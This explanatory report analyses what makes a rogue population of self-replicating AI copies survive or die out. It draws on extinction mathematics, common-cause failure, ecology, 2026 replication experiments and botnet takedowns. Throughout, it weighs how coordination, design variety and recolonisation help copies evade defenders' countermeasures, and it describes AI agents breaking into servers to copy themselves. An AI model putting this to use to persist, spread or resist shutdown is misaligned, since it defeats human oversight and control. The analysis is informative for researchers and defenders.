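Less severe shared variation can still raise the risk a great deal. Keiding proposed an approximation for large populations that combines both kinds of randomness. Write s for the growth margin and V for the variance in individual success, as before, and w for the variance in the growth factor that all copies share. The chance of extinction from n copies is then

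$$P(\text{extinction})\approx\left(1+\frac{w\,n}{V}\right)^{1-2s/w}$$

when w is less than 2s. With s at 0.1 and V at 2, a population of 100 has a 0.005% chance of extinction if it has only separate luck to fear. Setting w to 0.1 raises this to 17%, and even 1,000 copies would have a 2% chance.

Rapid recent growth also doesn't prove that a population is safe. *Sudden extinction of a critical branching process in random environment* (2008) examines populations whose expected log growth is zero and whose environments are sometimes extreme. When such a population lasts a long time before dying out, it is typically still exponentially large one generation before extinction, and a single very bad environment kills it.

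### Common-cause failure

Engineers face the same problem when they install backups. A hospital's two backup generators can both fail because they stand in the same flooded basement or run on the same contaminated fuel, which reliability engineers call *common-cause failure*. If each generator has a 1% chance of failing to start, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000 only if the failures are independent, and a shared cause makes it higher.

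Their simplest way to account for it is the *beta-factor model*, which assigns a fraction β of each component's failure probability, f, to causes that disable all the components together. The chance that n components all fail is then approximately

$$\beta f+[(1-\beta)f]^n.$$

If β is 0.1, both generators fail about 1 time in 925. With a third generator, the chance that all of them fail only drops to about 1 in 1,000, compared with one in a million if failures were independent.

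This is the common-shock formula in different notation. In the example of 20 copies, the common countermeasure accounts for 2 percentage points of each copy's 21.6% total monthly risk, so β is about 0.09. The intermediate population of 100 in the opening example had a β of 0.1. Engineers can estimate β from records of past failures, but no such records exist for rogue AI populations.

Separately built components can still fail for the same reason. In *N-version programming*, several isolated teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system acts on the majority answer. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (Hernandez-Castro and Rossman, 2018) reports that in experiments this improved reliability, but the versions did not fail independently. Programmers tend to make the same mistakes, such as mishandling values at the edge of the permitted range.

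### The software monoculture debate

In 2003 the security researcher Dan Geer and six co-authors argued that the dominance of Microsoft's operating systems endangered everyone who depended on computers. Their reasoning, as summarised in *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026), was that a flaw in one machine is also present in every other machine running the same system, so the harm from each flaw grows with the system's market share. In a rogue AI population, the copies are the vulnerable machines, and the defender takes the attacker's role, looking for a flaw they share.

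Hernandez-Castro and Rossman measured the diversity of desktop operating systems using an index from ecology, which converts a mixture into the number of equally common types that would be just as diverse. In June 2013, Windows ran on 91.5% of desktop computers, and Mac and Linux systems ran on the rest. The index was 1.39, closer to one system than two. Counting every version of each system as unrelated raised it to 3.97, but that overstates the diversity because versions share much of their code.

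The index is a poor guide to whether a population would survive, though. Suppose 990 copies have one design and 10 have another. The index is only 1.06, but a countermeasure against the main design would leave 10 copies. Those 10 would have a 63% chance of founding a new population, given the growth margin and variance used above.

Much of the later research favours diversity. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman describe a study of 2,270 vulnerabilities found over 18 years in 11 operating systems. It showed that a group of machines doing the same job would be much harder to defeat if they ran different operating systems. Zhang, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks*, simulated attacks that spread from computer to computer. Giving neighbouring computers different software helped, but changing the network helped more, particularly cutting links between computers with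 the same vulnerable software. By the same logic, a population whose copies share both code and a channel is more exposed than one whose copies share only code.

Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, found that diversity doesn't always help. They simulated attacks on an office network of 2,003 computers, which ran either one version of each program or a mixture of ten. The outcome depended mainly on the quality of the versions:

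- If the ten versions were as likely to be vulnerable as the single version, the attacker eventually compromised about the same share of programs in both networks.
- If they were twice as likely to be vulnerable, the mixed network ended up with 1.5 times as many compromised programs.
- If they were half as likely to be vulnerable, diversity in applications, libraries and operating systems together reduced the damage by 39%.

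Chen and colleagues point out that the second case is realistic, since writing several versions costs more than writing one and the quality of each may suffer. They also found that extra versions helped little when the attacker could exploit every flaw in them. When the attacker was limited to two exploits for each program, security improved only with more than about ten versions.

Another result matters more for a population's survival. As the attacker gained new exploits, damage rose in sudden jumps in the uniform network and gradually in the mixed one. Average damage could be the same in both, but only the uniform network could lose a large part of itself to one new exploit.

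If a defender has a 20% chance of defeating any given design, a population with one design loses 20% of its copies on average, and so does a population split evenly among ten independent designs. But the first population has a 20% chance of losing everything, while the second has a chance of about 1 in 10 million. Even if the ten designs were weaker and the defender had a 40% chance against each, the risk of total loss would be only about 1 in 10,000, although average losses would double. An office manager trying to limit average losses would reject that trade, but a population that only needs some copies to survive could gain from it, provided the designs don't share a hidden flaw.

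Coordination tends to make a population more uniform, though it doesn't have to. A coordinator that finds a better version has a reason to install it everywhere, and one version takes less work to test and maintain than ten. Copies that each modified themselves would tend to diverge.

### The Gros Michel banana

The Gros Michel, once the leading commercial banana, is a biological example of a monoculture's weakness. Its plants were clones, and a soil fungus that causes Panama disease infected so many of them that growers replaced the variety around 1950. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman, who use the case as a parallel for software, note that growers then planted another clone, the Cavendish, on a similar scale. A related strain of the fungus now threatens the Cavendish.

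The banana case illustrates the danger of shared code better than the danger of coordination, since banana plants don't follow a plan or exchange messages. The Gros Michel also didn't disappear, though it stopped being viable as a major crop. The disease took decades to spread from plantation to plantation, while a defender might strike much faster. However, clones can't evolve resistance to a new disease, whereas AI copies might be able to adapt. Like the growers, a coordinator could abandon a defeated design and rebuild with another, but if it again used only one design, the population would be as exposed as before.

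### What shared code, plans and channels each invite

Copies that share the same code are vulnerable to a countermeasure that targets either the copies themselves or the machines that run them. Security companies could distribute a way to recognise the program, or software makers could fix the flaw it uses to get into new machines. Defenders need to study only one captured copy to develop the countermeasure, but they must then get it to every machine running a copy. If many owners never installed the update, some copies would survive.

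When every copy follows the same plan, a single countermeasure can affect them all by changing the conditions the plan relies on. For example, if every copy earns money in the same way, a payment company could close that source of income without locating any of them. The copies would fail over time as their money ran out, and the population would shrink because it could no longer afford replacements.

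Lande's result for negative growth describes this kind of decline. If the population shrinks at a continuous rate of 20% a month, 100 copies take about 23 months to fall to one, and 1,000 take about 35. Ten times as many copies therefore last only about a year longer. Even so, the decline may be slow enough for the population to find another source of income, so a countermeasure against a plan gives it more time to adapt than a sudden one does.

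A defender who takes over a shared command channel, rather than just cutting it, may be able to order every copy to shut down, as police have sometimes done with botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The order would also reach copies that the defender could never have found. The copies can protect themselves by checking that orders are genuine, but this fails if the defender controls whatever the check relies on.

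The coordinator could also cause the same loss as a successful attack by accidentally sending a seriously faulty update to all copies at once. This risk belongs in c even if no defender knows the population exists.

Each separate weakness increases a population's risk of extinction. If its code, plans and communication channel each carry an independent 1% monthly chance of a total loss, the chance of extinction within 24 months is 51%, compared with 21% for a population with only one of these weaknesses.

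### Whether such a countermeasure exists

People who think coordination helps a population survive can object that this argument depends on c, which nobody has measured. A countermeasure that removes every copy requires a weakness that all the copies share, a defender who finds it, and a way to exploit it everywhere before the population reacts. If any of these is missing, c is close to zero and the population keeps the benefits of coordination with almost no added risk.

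Evidence from ordinary software gives this objection some support. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos report estimates that attackers ever exploit fewer than 6% of published vulnerabilities. But they also say that exploitation depends on how widely people use the affected software, so the low figure partly reflects attackers' lack of interest. Governments would have far more reason to attack a large rogue population than criminals have to attack an obscure program.

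The risk of extinction over time also depends on whether c is a fresh risk every month or a fixed fact that nobody knows yet. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the copies share a fatal weakness, which defenders would then have a 20% chance of using in any month. The risk in the first month is 2%, as in the original example. But the chance of extinction within 24 months is only about 10%, compared with 38% for a fresh 2% risk every month, because the other 90% of populations have no such weakness. A population that lasted a year would have less than a 1% chance of having it.

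That reassurance would fade if new weaknesses kept appearing. Geer asked whether software vulnerabilities are sparse, so that each repair leaves noticeably fewer, or dense, so that each makes almost no difference. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite evidence on both sides. Ozment and Schechter found that reports of long-standing flaws in the OpenBSD operating system became rarer over seven and a half years, although the median flaw lasted at least 2.6 years. Rescorla found that people kept discovering flaws in two web server programs at a roughly steady rate. A rogue population that keeps changing its code would also keep adding flaws, so its coordinator could not assume that surviving so far had brought c down to zero.

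Delivering the countermeasure may be the harder problem for the defender. If it reaches each copy with an independent probability of 95%, it has a 36% chance of removing all 20 copies but only a 0.6% chance of removing all 100, so having more copies again helps the population survive. Extra copies would not help in the same way if the defender had taken over the command channel, because one order could reach every copy that was listening.

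How small c must be depends on how well the copies would do without coordination. Suppose q is still 0.2, a coordinator could maintain 20 copies, and independent copies could maintain only three but would have no common weakness. Coordination would improve the population's chances of survival if c were below q³, or 0.8% a month. If the independent copies could maintain ten, c would have to be below q¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. Coordination can therefore help a small population even if it adds a modest risk of total loss, but a large population is so unlikely to die out through separate failures that almost any shared weakness makes it worse off.

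## The case that what is shared matters more than coordination itself

On the third view, the danger of losing every copy at once depends mostly on what the copies share. A countermeasure against a design works on every copy that has the design, whether or not anything directs those copies, and a coordinator can direct copies that have little in common.

### The four combinations

Identical copies under one coordinator cope well with random losses because the coordinator orders replacements when some fail. But they are vulnerable to a single countermeasure, which can target either their shared design or the channel the coordinator uses to reach them.

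Identical copies without a coordinator still share the same design flaw, so isolating them from one another doesn't protect them from a countermeasure that exploits it. Nothing replaces the copies they lose to a run of bad luck. Their only advantage is that a defender has no command channel to take over.

Copies of several designs under one coordinator can lose one design and rebuild from the others. Their main weakness is the coordination itself, since one order or faulty update might still reach them all. Varied copies without a coordinator avoid that weakness, but a countermeasure may leave them as a few small groups that cannot help one another, and small groups often die out by chance.

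A rough calculation shows how much each property is worth. Suppose a population starts with n copies, divided equally among k designs, and that defenders have a separate chance u of defeating each design soon after the start. Whatever remains then faces random losses, for which the earlier approximation $e^{-2sn/V}$ gives the chance of extinction. The chance that the whole population dies out is

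$$P=\left[u+(1-u)\,e^{-2sn/(kV)}\right]^k.$$

In the table, the growth margin s is 0.1, u is 20%, and a varied population has four designs. As before, coordination cuts the variance V from 2 to 0.5. The last two columns add a 10% chance that defenders destroy a coordinated population through its channel. (All these values are invented.)

| Population | 20 copies, random losses only | 20 copies, designs also at risk | 20 copies, designs and channel at risk | 100 copies, designs and channel at risk |
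|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, uncoordinated | 14% | 31% | 31% | 20% |
| Identical, coordinated | 0.03% | 20% | 28% | 28% |
| Varied, uncoordinated | 14% | 22% | 22% | 0.5% |
| Varied, coordinated | 0.03% | 0.9% | 11% | 10% |

With 20 copies, an identical, uncoordinated population does worst once the designs are at risk. Adding coordination to that population helps about as much as adding variety, and adding both helps far more than adding either alone. The third view is therefore too strong for small populations, where replacing random losses matters about as much as having several designs.

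Variety helps much more with 100 copies, cutting an uncoordinated population's risk of total loss from 20% to 0.5%. Coordination through a perfectly safe channel could then lower the risk only to 0.16%, so coordination stops being worthwhile once the channel adds more than about a 0.3% chance of total loss. For the varied population of 20, the limit is about 21%.

The calculation favors variety by assuming that the four designs fail independently. A 5% chance of a flaw common to all four would make every figure in the last three columns at least 5%. The calculation also assumes varied copies grow as fast as identical ones, although building and maintaining four designs takes more work.

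### Linked populations in ecology

The closest result in ecology concerns *metapopulations*, which are sets of local populations linked by migration, such as butterflies in scattered meadows. If the butterflies in one meadow die out, migrants from another can start a new population there, which ecologists call recolonisation.

Richard Levins gave the standard model in 1969. Let P be the share of suitable sites that are occupied, r the rate at which an occupied site sends out successful colonists, and e the rate at which local populations die out. Then

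$$\frac{dP}{dt}=rP(1-P)-eP.$$

The metapopulation persists if r is larger than e, and the occupied share settles at 1 − e/r. The condition r > e is the same as the condition b > d for a growing population of copies, but applied to whole groups instead of individual copies. No single group has to survive for long if groups start new ones faster than they die.

Recolonisation can greatly reduce the chance that a whole population dies out. Suppose there are five groups of AI copies, each with an independent 10% chance of dying out in any month. If no group restarts another, there is a 66% chance that all five are gone within two years. If the surviving groups restart the dead ones every month, the chance falls to about 0.02%.

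In 1968 the Dutch ecologist P. J. den Boer argued that a population spread over places with different conditions is more stable, because a season that is bad in one place may be good in another. He called this the spreading of risk. He later compared two species of ground beetle. The local groups of one species rose and fell largely out of step, and that species had better prospects of long survival than the other, whose groups tended to rise and fall together. Both species lived in many places, so being spread out was not enough on its own.

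Levins's model leaves this out, since it treats local extinctions as independent. Harrison and Quinn found in 1989 that correlated environments shorten a metapopulation's expected life and reduce the benefit of having more local populations. For example, if ten groups each have an independent 20% chance of dying out in a period, the chance of losing all ten at once is about 1 in 10 million. If instead a quarter of periods are bad for every group, with a 65% risk for each, and the risk is 5% in the other periods, the average is still 20%, but the chance of losing all ten in one period rises to about 1 in 300.

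Populations that never exchange members can still fluctuate together because they have the same weather. Ecologists call this the *Moran effect*. Uncoordinated AI copies that rent from one cloud company are in a similar position.

Migration can also raise the risk that all the populations die out together. In 1997 Heino, Kaitala, Ranta and Lindström simulated a set of local populations that exchanged migrants and suffered both local and global disturbances. The more closely the local populations rose and fell together, the more often the whole set died out. Global disturbances synchronised them most, migration synchronised them less, and purely local disturbances made them less synchronised.

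*Coherence and conservation* (Earn, Levin and Rohani, 2000) applies the same concern to wildlife corridors, the strips of habitat that conservationists create so that animals can move between isolated areas. Corridors may also synchronise the populations they connect, and so raise the danger that all of them die out. The paper identifies general conditions under which connected populations can or cannot synchronise, and relates these conditions to the chances of local and global extinction.

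A case with two groups shows what such a condition looks like. Suppose each group sends a fraction m of its members to the other in every period. Migration alone multiplies the difference between their sizes by 1 − 2m. If the local dynamics would otherwise multiply a small difference by a, the groups come into step when

$$a\,(1-2m)<1.$$

When a is 1.5, this happens once each group exchanges more than about 17% of its members, and when a is 3, the threshold rises to 33%. Populations with very unstable local dynamics therefore need a lot of migration to synchronise. This agrees with the simulations by Heino and his co-authors, in which chaotic local populations almost always stayed unsynchronised.

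Experiments suggest that some linking between populations helps them survive, but that more linking is not always better. In *Extinction Dynamics in Experimental Metapopulations*, connected populations lasted longer than isolated ones, and the risk of extinction rose sharply once the distance between local populations passed a threshold. But the most connected populations did not last longest, and the accompanying simulations also showed a higher risk at the highest migration rates.

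However, synchrony doesn't always cancel the benefit of links. *A dispersal-induced paradox* shows with a series of models that, in many realistic scenarios, movement between populations can be expected to make them both more synchronised and more stable. A link that synchronises two groups may still do more good than harm if it also keeps both groups' numbers from falling very low.

The example of five AI groups shows the same trade-off. Suppose the links that allow monthly restarts also create a 1% monthly chance that one event destroys all five. The chance of extinction within two years is then 21%, far above the 0.02% without that shared risk but still well below the 66% for five groups with no links. It would take about 20 unlinked groups to do slightly better, at 19%.

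Links between AI groups differ from animal migration in what they carry. A migrating beetle adds one beetle where it arrives and leaves the residents unchanged. A link between AI groups can carry replacement copies, but it can also carry an update that changes every copy already there, so it can make groups alike much faster than migration can. On the other hand, the danger in the ecological models comes largely from populations that boom and crash together, and a rogue AI population need not grow that way. The ecological results support the claim that links can both protect and endanger a population, but they don't show how many links would suit a population of AI systems.

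### How replacement erases variety

The strongest objection to the third view is that sharing and coordination may be hard to separate in practice. A coordinator replaces a lost AI by copying another, usually one that works, and each such replacement makes the population a little more uniform.

Suppose a population of 20 starts with five copies of each of four designs, loses two copies a month and replaces them. If each replacement duplicates a survivor chosen at random, the chance that two randomly chosen copies have different designs falls slowly, from 79% to an average of about 61% after two years. If the coordinator always installs the design it considers best, the other three designs shrink from 75% of the population to about 6% over the same period. These are original calculations that ignore any countermeasure.

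A coordinator could avoid this by replacing each lost copy with another of the same design, but it would then have to keep running designs it considers inferior. It would also have to value variety before any countermeasure had made the benefit clear.

Uncoordinated populations also lose variety, though less severely, because a design that replicates faster becomes more common without anyone choosing it. Most of the systems researchers have built start with no variety anyway, since every copy descends from one program.

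### What Palisade's replicas shared

In 2026, researchers published three prototypes of self-replicating AI, all run in controlled test environments. The prototypes differ considerably in what each copy needs from the others.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests. They ran more than 1,000 experiments with open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) and commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial models could not copy their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead.

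| Model directing the replication | Model it installed | Successful runs, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The rates rose quickly between generations. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had managed 6%, and GPT-5, released that August, had managed none.

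For population growth, the more important test was whether a replica could make another. Starting from replicas that earlier agents had set up, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of runs against a second server and 6% against a third. At a 6% success rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts during its life to replace itself on average. Refusals would raise that number, since the model declined the task in 327 of 421 runs at the third server. The same model never refused at the second server, so refusal was not a fixed trait of the weights.

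In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B passed through three vulnerable servers in turn, on machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The whole run took 2 hours 41 minutes and needed only one prompt, which each copy gave to the next.

These replicas had the same weights and prompt but no link between them, which put them close to the identical, uncoordinated combination. Each ran its own model, so removing one server would have left the rest running and able to replicate. The agents varied the setup slightly between replicas, using different folders and start-up scripts. That may make replicas harder for a defender to recognise, but it doesn't protect them against a flaw in their shared model.

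In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was running on. This created a shared dependency that nobody had asked for. If a whole population did this, Hugging Face could stop it from growing by removing the file. Existing copies would keep running, and any that still held the weights could go back to passing them on directly.

The tests were easy by real-world standards. Each server had a single simple weakness and no defensive layers, and the prompt told the agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues say that finding vulnerable servers with graphics processors (GPUs) suitable for running large models is probably the main bottleneck outside a laboratory. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments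 to "soft jelly".

### What the Toronto worm's copies shared

A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Older worms carry a fixed set of methods, so software makers can stop them by fixing the flaws those methods exploit. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm that uses an open-weight language model to work out a new approach for each machine.

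The team, led from the University of Toronto, ran the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common weaknesses. Each run lasted seven days without human direction. On average, the worm gained high-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

The worm's varied methods of entry remove one kind of shared weakness, because copies can look for other flaws if one is repaired. Copies also used published security notices to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Blocking the worm's entry would therefore require dealing with many flaws at once.

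The copies varied much less than their methods. They used the same model and surrounding software, so anything that reliably disabled either would work on every copy. Guan and colleagues also built in features to contain the worm's spread, a deliberate shared weakness that a hostile developer would have left out.

Their design also creates groups of machines that can fail together. A machine with a suitable GPU runs the language model, and weaker machines, such as household devices, send it their requests. Guan and colleagues conclude that there is no single point of control whose removal would stop the spread. That is true of the whole network once several machines run the model, but a weak machine can do little if it loses contact with every machine that runs it.

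Counting infected machines therefore exaggerates the worm's safety from random losses. Suppose that four of 20 infected machines run the model and the other 16 rely on them. If each machine has a separate 10% chance of failing in a month, the chance that all 20 fail is 1 in 10^20. But the population can no longer reason if just the four running the model fail, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. By the definition of a copy used here, this population arguably has four copies, not 20.

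Guan and colleagues deliberately put weaknesses in the machines and left out improvements that would have made the worm harder to notice. The work was still under peer review when they released it. It shows that one small model can keep a worm going across different kinds of machine, but it doesn't show how long such a worm would last against people trying to remove it.

### The directing model in Anthropic's test

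Anthropic published Zhou and Freeman's study on replication outside data centres on 12 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes several experiments, only one of which tested spread across a network.

That experiment used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and had a connection deliberately left open. A model called GLM-5.2 directed the replication and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller model was working on all eight machines in four of five trials and on seven in the other. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it did not fit on the machines and ran on a separate server throughout. None of the other open-weight models tested completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's direction.

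The eight machines therefore depended on one server for any further growth, much like the population of 100 in the opening example. Their dependence was slightly less complete, because the small models could have kept answering requests after GLM-5.2 stopped. But the small models could not have added others, so they were not copies by the definition used here, and the population was one copy with eight installations.

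Anthropic nevertheless warned that such a replicator would be hard to stop. The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* quotes the company's reason, that "there's no centralised point to shut off". The warning concerns a future replicator in which small models do all the work themselves, so it is compatible with the experiment. But the network test isn't evidence for the warning, because the experiment's arrangement still had a central point. Security specialists have also questioned how hard a real replicator would be to shut down.

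Other results bear on whether small models could do without the central server. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, set up a running model on eight of nine types of hardware. Anthropic projected from past rates of progress that models of about 30 billion parameters could reach the level needed for autonomous replication by the end of 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that the tests removed some security steps, so a model that reached that level might still fail on properly protected devices.

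Cheap devices would also make replication slow. Tom's Hardware reports that, at the speed Anthropic measured on Android TV boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would need between 28 and 51 hours to set up a model on a new machine. Gemma4-26B-A4B, the larger model that Anthropic spread over 15 boxes, would need between 71 and 150 hours. If each box had a 1% chance of dropping out on any day, a 15-box copy with no spares would last about a week on average, not much longer than the 150 hours of the slowest set-up.

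The study also tested a way of sharing knowledge that needs no central server. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B instances rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation when they could read notes left by earlier instances. Such notes can spread a useful discovery to all of a copy's descendants, which would keep it even if a command channel were cut. A mistaken or planted note could spread in the same way, but only to the descendants of the copy that received it, whereas a coordinator's faulty update could reach every copy at once.

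| Prototype | What the copies had in common | Effect of losing one important machine |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade's chain | Weights, most software and the prompt | The other copies keep running and can replicate |
| Toronto worm | Weights and software, with nearby machines sharing one running model | Weaker machines stop working if they cannot reach another machine that runs the model |
| Anthropic's network test | One directing model on a separate server | Installed models keep running, but replication stops |

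All three systems had shared weights, but they differed greatly in how much one machine's failure would matter. This fits the third view better than a simple contrast between coordinated and uncoordinated populations. None of the researchers set out to compare ways of organising a population, so the comparison is based on how the systems were built, not on observing their responses to a countermeasure.

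### Smaller copies and mixed swarms

An agent can also replicate without copying any weights. *Personality self-replicators* considers agents like OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, whose character and instructions are stored in a small set of text files. Such an agent needs to copy only those files, because the language model it uses for reasoning runs elsewhere. Copying is therefore much easier than in Palisade's experiments, but the agent relies more on outside resources.

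If all the copies used one company's model, that company could stop them all by refusing their requests, even if the copies had never communicated and had very different instructions. If the copies could switch to another company's model, or to open-weight models on other people's machines, the refusal might only interrupt them. A coordinator would make little difference to either outcome, except that it might arrange the switch sooner.

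The Indian Express quotes Anthropic as saying that a swarm of different models, on different hardware and with different ways of replicating, might be a "more realistic" worst case than a single model with one strategy. Among the four combinations, such a swarm counts as a varied population, though the remark does not specify whether anything would coordinate it. The earlier table is based on a 10% chance that defenders destroy a coordinated population through its channel. On that assumption, coordination lowers the risk of extinction from 22% to 11% for a varied population of 20, but raises it from 0.5% to 10% for one of 100.

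No published experiment has tested such a swarm. Its members would also have to differ in the right ways. If ten different models all spread to the same make of television box, the swarm would survive a flaw in any one model, but a security update from the manufacturer could still shut out all ten.

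## What the record of worms and botnets shows

The danger that central coordination poses to a rogue AI population depends heavily on how often a single action can remove every copy, and nobody has measured that for AI. The closest evidence comes from malicious software. Police forces, courts and security companies have spent about two decades trying to shut down large populations of coordinated programs, some spanning millions of machines.

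A botnet is a group of hijacked machines, called bots, that carry out commands from its operators. Some worms build botnets as they spread, but other botnets grow only while their operators keep infecting new machines. Commands usually come from a *command server*, which each bot contacts regularly, often by looking up a web domain. In a *peer-to-peer* botnet, the bots pass commands to one another. If defenders take over the server or domain that bots contact, they can reply in the operators' place or just log the requests. A server that collects these requests is called a *sinkhole*.

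News reports use the word "takedown" for very different results. An operation may remove the program from every machine, leave it installed but cut off the people who controlled it, or succeed only until the operators rebuild. The differences matter for a rogue AI population because copies that have lost their coordinator may still be able to replicate.

### WannaCry's accidental off switch

In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. It encrypted the files on each computer and demanded a ransom. Nobody needed to direct it, but before doing any damage, each copy tried to contact the same long, meaningless web address and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address on 12 May, the day the outbreak began, and the worm largely stopped spreading within hours. Europol,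 the EU's police agency, estimated that it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

Registering the address did not help computers that WannaCry had already encrypted. Copies on networks that blocked access to the address could keep spreading, and within days other people had released versions without a working kill switch. A variant halted production at the chipmaker TSMC in August 2018, more than a year after Hutchins had stopped the original.

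WannaCry's copies were uncoordinated but shared a fatal weakness in their code, which supports the view that copies don't need a coordinator to be lost together. Defenders were also lucky, because WannaCry's programmers had written the kill switch themselves and could easily have left it out. A rogue AI population would have a kill switch only through a similar accident, or if its developers had built in a safeguard, as Guan and colleagues did for the Toronto worm.

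### Conficker after its operators lost control

Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, had a command channel that was much harder to block. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that each infected machine tried to contact 250 new web addresses every day. The operators could send new instructions by registering any one of them, so defenders had to block them all.

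In late January 2009, Microsoft, domain registries, antivirus companies and academics formed the Conficker Working Group to do this. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, also took part. *Conficker Summary and Review*, by ICANN's security technologist Piscitello (2010), describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year. The group mostly succeeded, but two small errors in March let the operators reach some of the machines and install a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day and could also receive updates from other infected machines.

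Such a defence has to work every day, because a single opening is enough for the operators. If a block holds on 99% of days and each day is independent, it has only about a 3% chance of holding for a whole year. Even so, the operators lost most of the botnet and eventually abandoned it.

Conficker kept spreading after it lost its operators, because infected machines searched for new targets automatically. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the blocking began, apparently because the worm was running out of vulnerable computers. More than five million computers were still infected in early 2011.

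Asghari and colleagues used sinkhole records from 62 countries to measure what happened next. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. The slowest countries managed about 23% and the fastest more than 50%. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. At the median rate, the population halves about every 18 months, and a million infections would take roughly 30 years to dwindle to one. (The last two figures are original calculations.)

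Conficker infections declined smoothly, which suggests that people cleaned or replaced their machines at different times. Several countries, including Germany and Japan, had set up national centres to help, but Asghari and colleagues found no evidence that these sped up the decline. Some internet providers may have ignored the infections because Conficker no longer seemed dangerous.

Conficker therefore lost its shared channel but kept most of its infected machines, which could then be lost only separately. Unlike the Toronto worm, the remaining copies could not develop new ways to spread, so Conficker shrank as vulnerable machines became scarcer.

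### Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker

Gameover Zeus, which stole banking passwords, used peer-to-peer control instead of the central command servers of earlier Zeus programs. It emerged around September 2011. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* estimates that 500,000 to 1 million computers were infected in 2014 and that losses exceeded $100 million.

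An American court authorised investigators to redirect the bots' requests for instructions to substitute servers, because seizing one server would not have been enough. Authorities in more than ten countries and many security companies took part. The Shadowserver Foundation, which provided some of the infrastructure, dates the takeover to 30 May 2014.

About six weeks later, *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that all or nearly all active bots were communicating only with the substitute server. The criminals had lost control of almost the entire botnet, but the number of infected computers had fallen by just 31%. The botnet had no single server, but its machines presumably followed the same rules for finding one another, which defenders could exploit.

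The operation also disabled Cryptolocker, a ransomware program that had infected more than 234,000 computers by April 2014 and spread partly through Gameover Zeus. Cryptolocker could not encrypt files without its servers, so cutting it off from them made it useless even on newly infected machines. Cutting Conficker's channel did not stop it, because it needed no instructions to spread.

The people behind Gameover Zeus soon returned. According to the technology journalist Gregg Keizer, the security company SecureWorks found them emailing new malware from at least 10 July. They were building a new population because they couldn't reach the old one. They had switched to a more centralised command system, which may have been quicker to rebuild but gave defenders an easier target.

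### The order that removed Emotet

Emotet began in 2014 as banking malware and grew into a service that installed other criminals' programs on the machines it had infected. In January 2021 an international police operation took control of its servers. ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* cites an FBI count of about 1.6 million computers infected at some point in the previous nine and a half months.

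Police then used Emotet's own command channel to send infected machines an update that would uninstall the malware at 1 p.m. on 25 April, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* reports that roughly one million computers received it.

This case came the closest of these to total removal, and it shows how much damage a hostile takeover of a command channel can do. Police didn't have to find the computers or persuade their owners to act, because the bots accepted whatever the servers sent. A computer that had been switched off since January would presumably have missed the update, but a few remaining bots could do little as a botnet without working servers.

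The update left behind other malware that Emotet had installed, as Vumetric's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* (2021) notes. Emotet had distributed several such programs, including TrickBot. In November 2021, ten months after police seized the servers, machines infected with TrickBot began installing a rebuilt version of Emotet.

Emotet's return resembles the recolonisation of an empty meadow in the ecological models, except that people arranged it. Its operators had kept the ability to rebuild, and TrickBot gave them access to a separate group of infected machines.

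### Mirai's many descendants

Mirai, which appeared in 2016, infected routers, cameras and other household devices, many of which still had their factory passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017) put the botnet's peak at about 600,000 devices. One of its attacks disrupted Dyn, a company that helped computers find websites, and made Amazon, Netflix and other large sites hard to reach.

At the end of September 2016, one of Mirai's creators published its code, and other people used it to build their own botnets. American prosecutors obtained guilty pleas from three of the creators in December 2017, but by then prosecuting them could not end Mirai, because no single command server controlled all the botnets built from its code.

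Some defences worked on many devices without reaching a command server. Internet providers told customers that their devices had Mirai and restricted their internet access until they dealt with it, which Bonifacic says was very effective. Better passwords also protect a device against every botnet that relies on guessing passwords. But each provider or owner has to act, so these measures take effect gradually.

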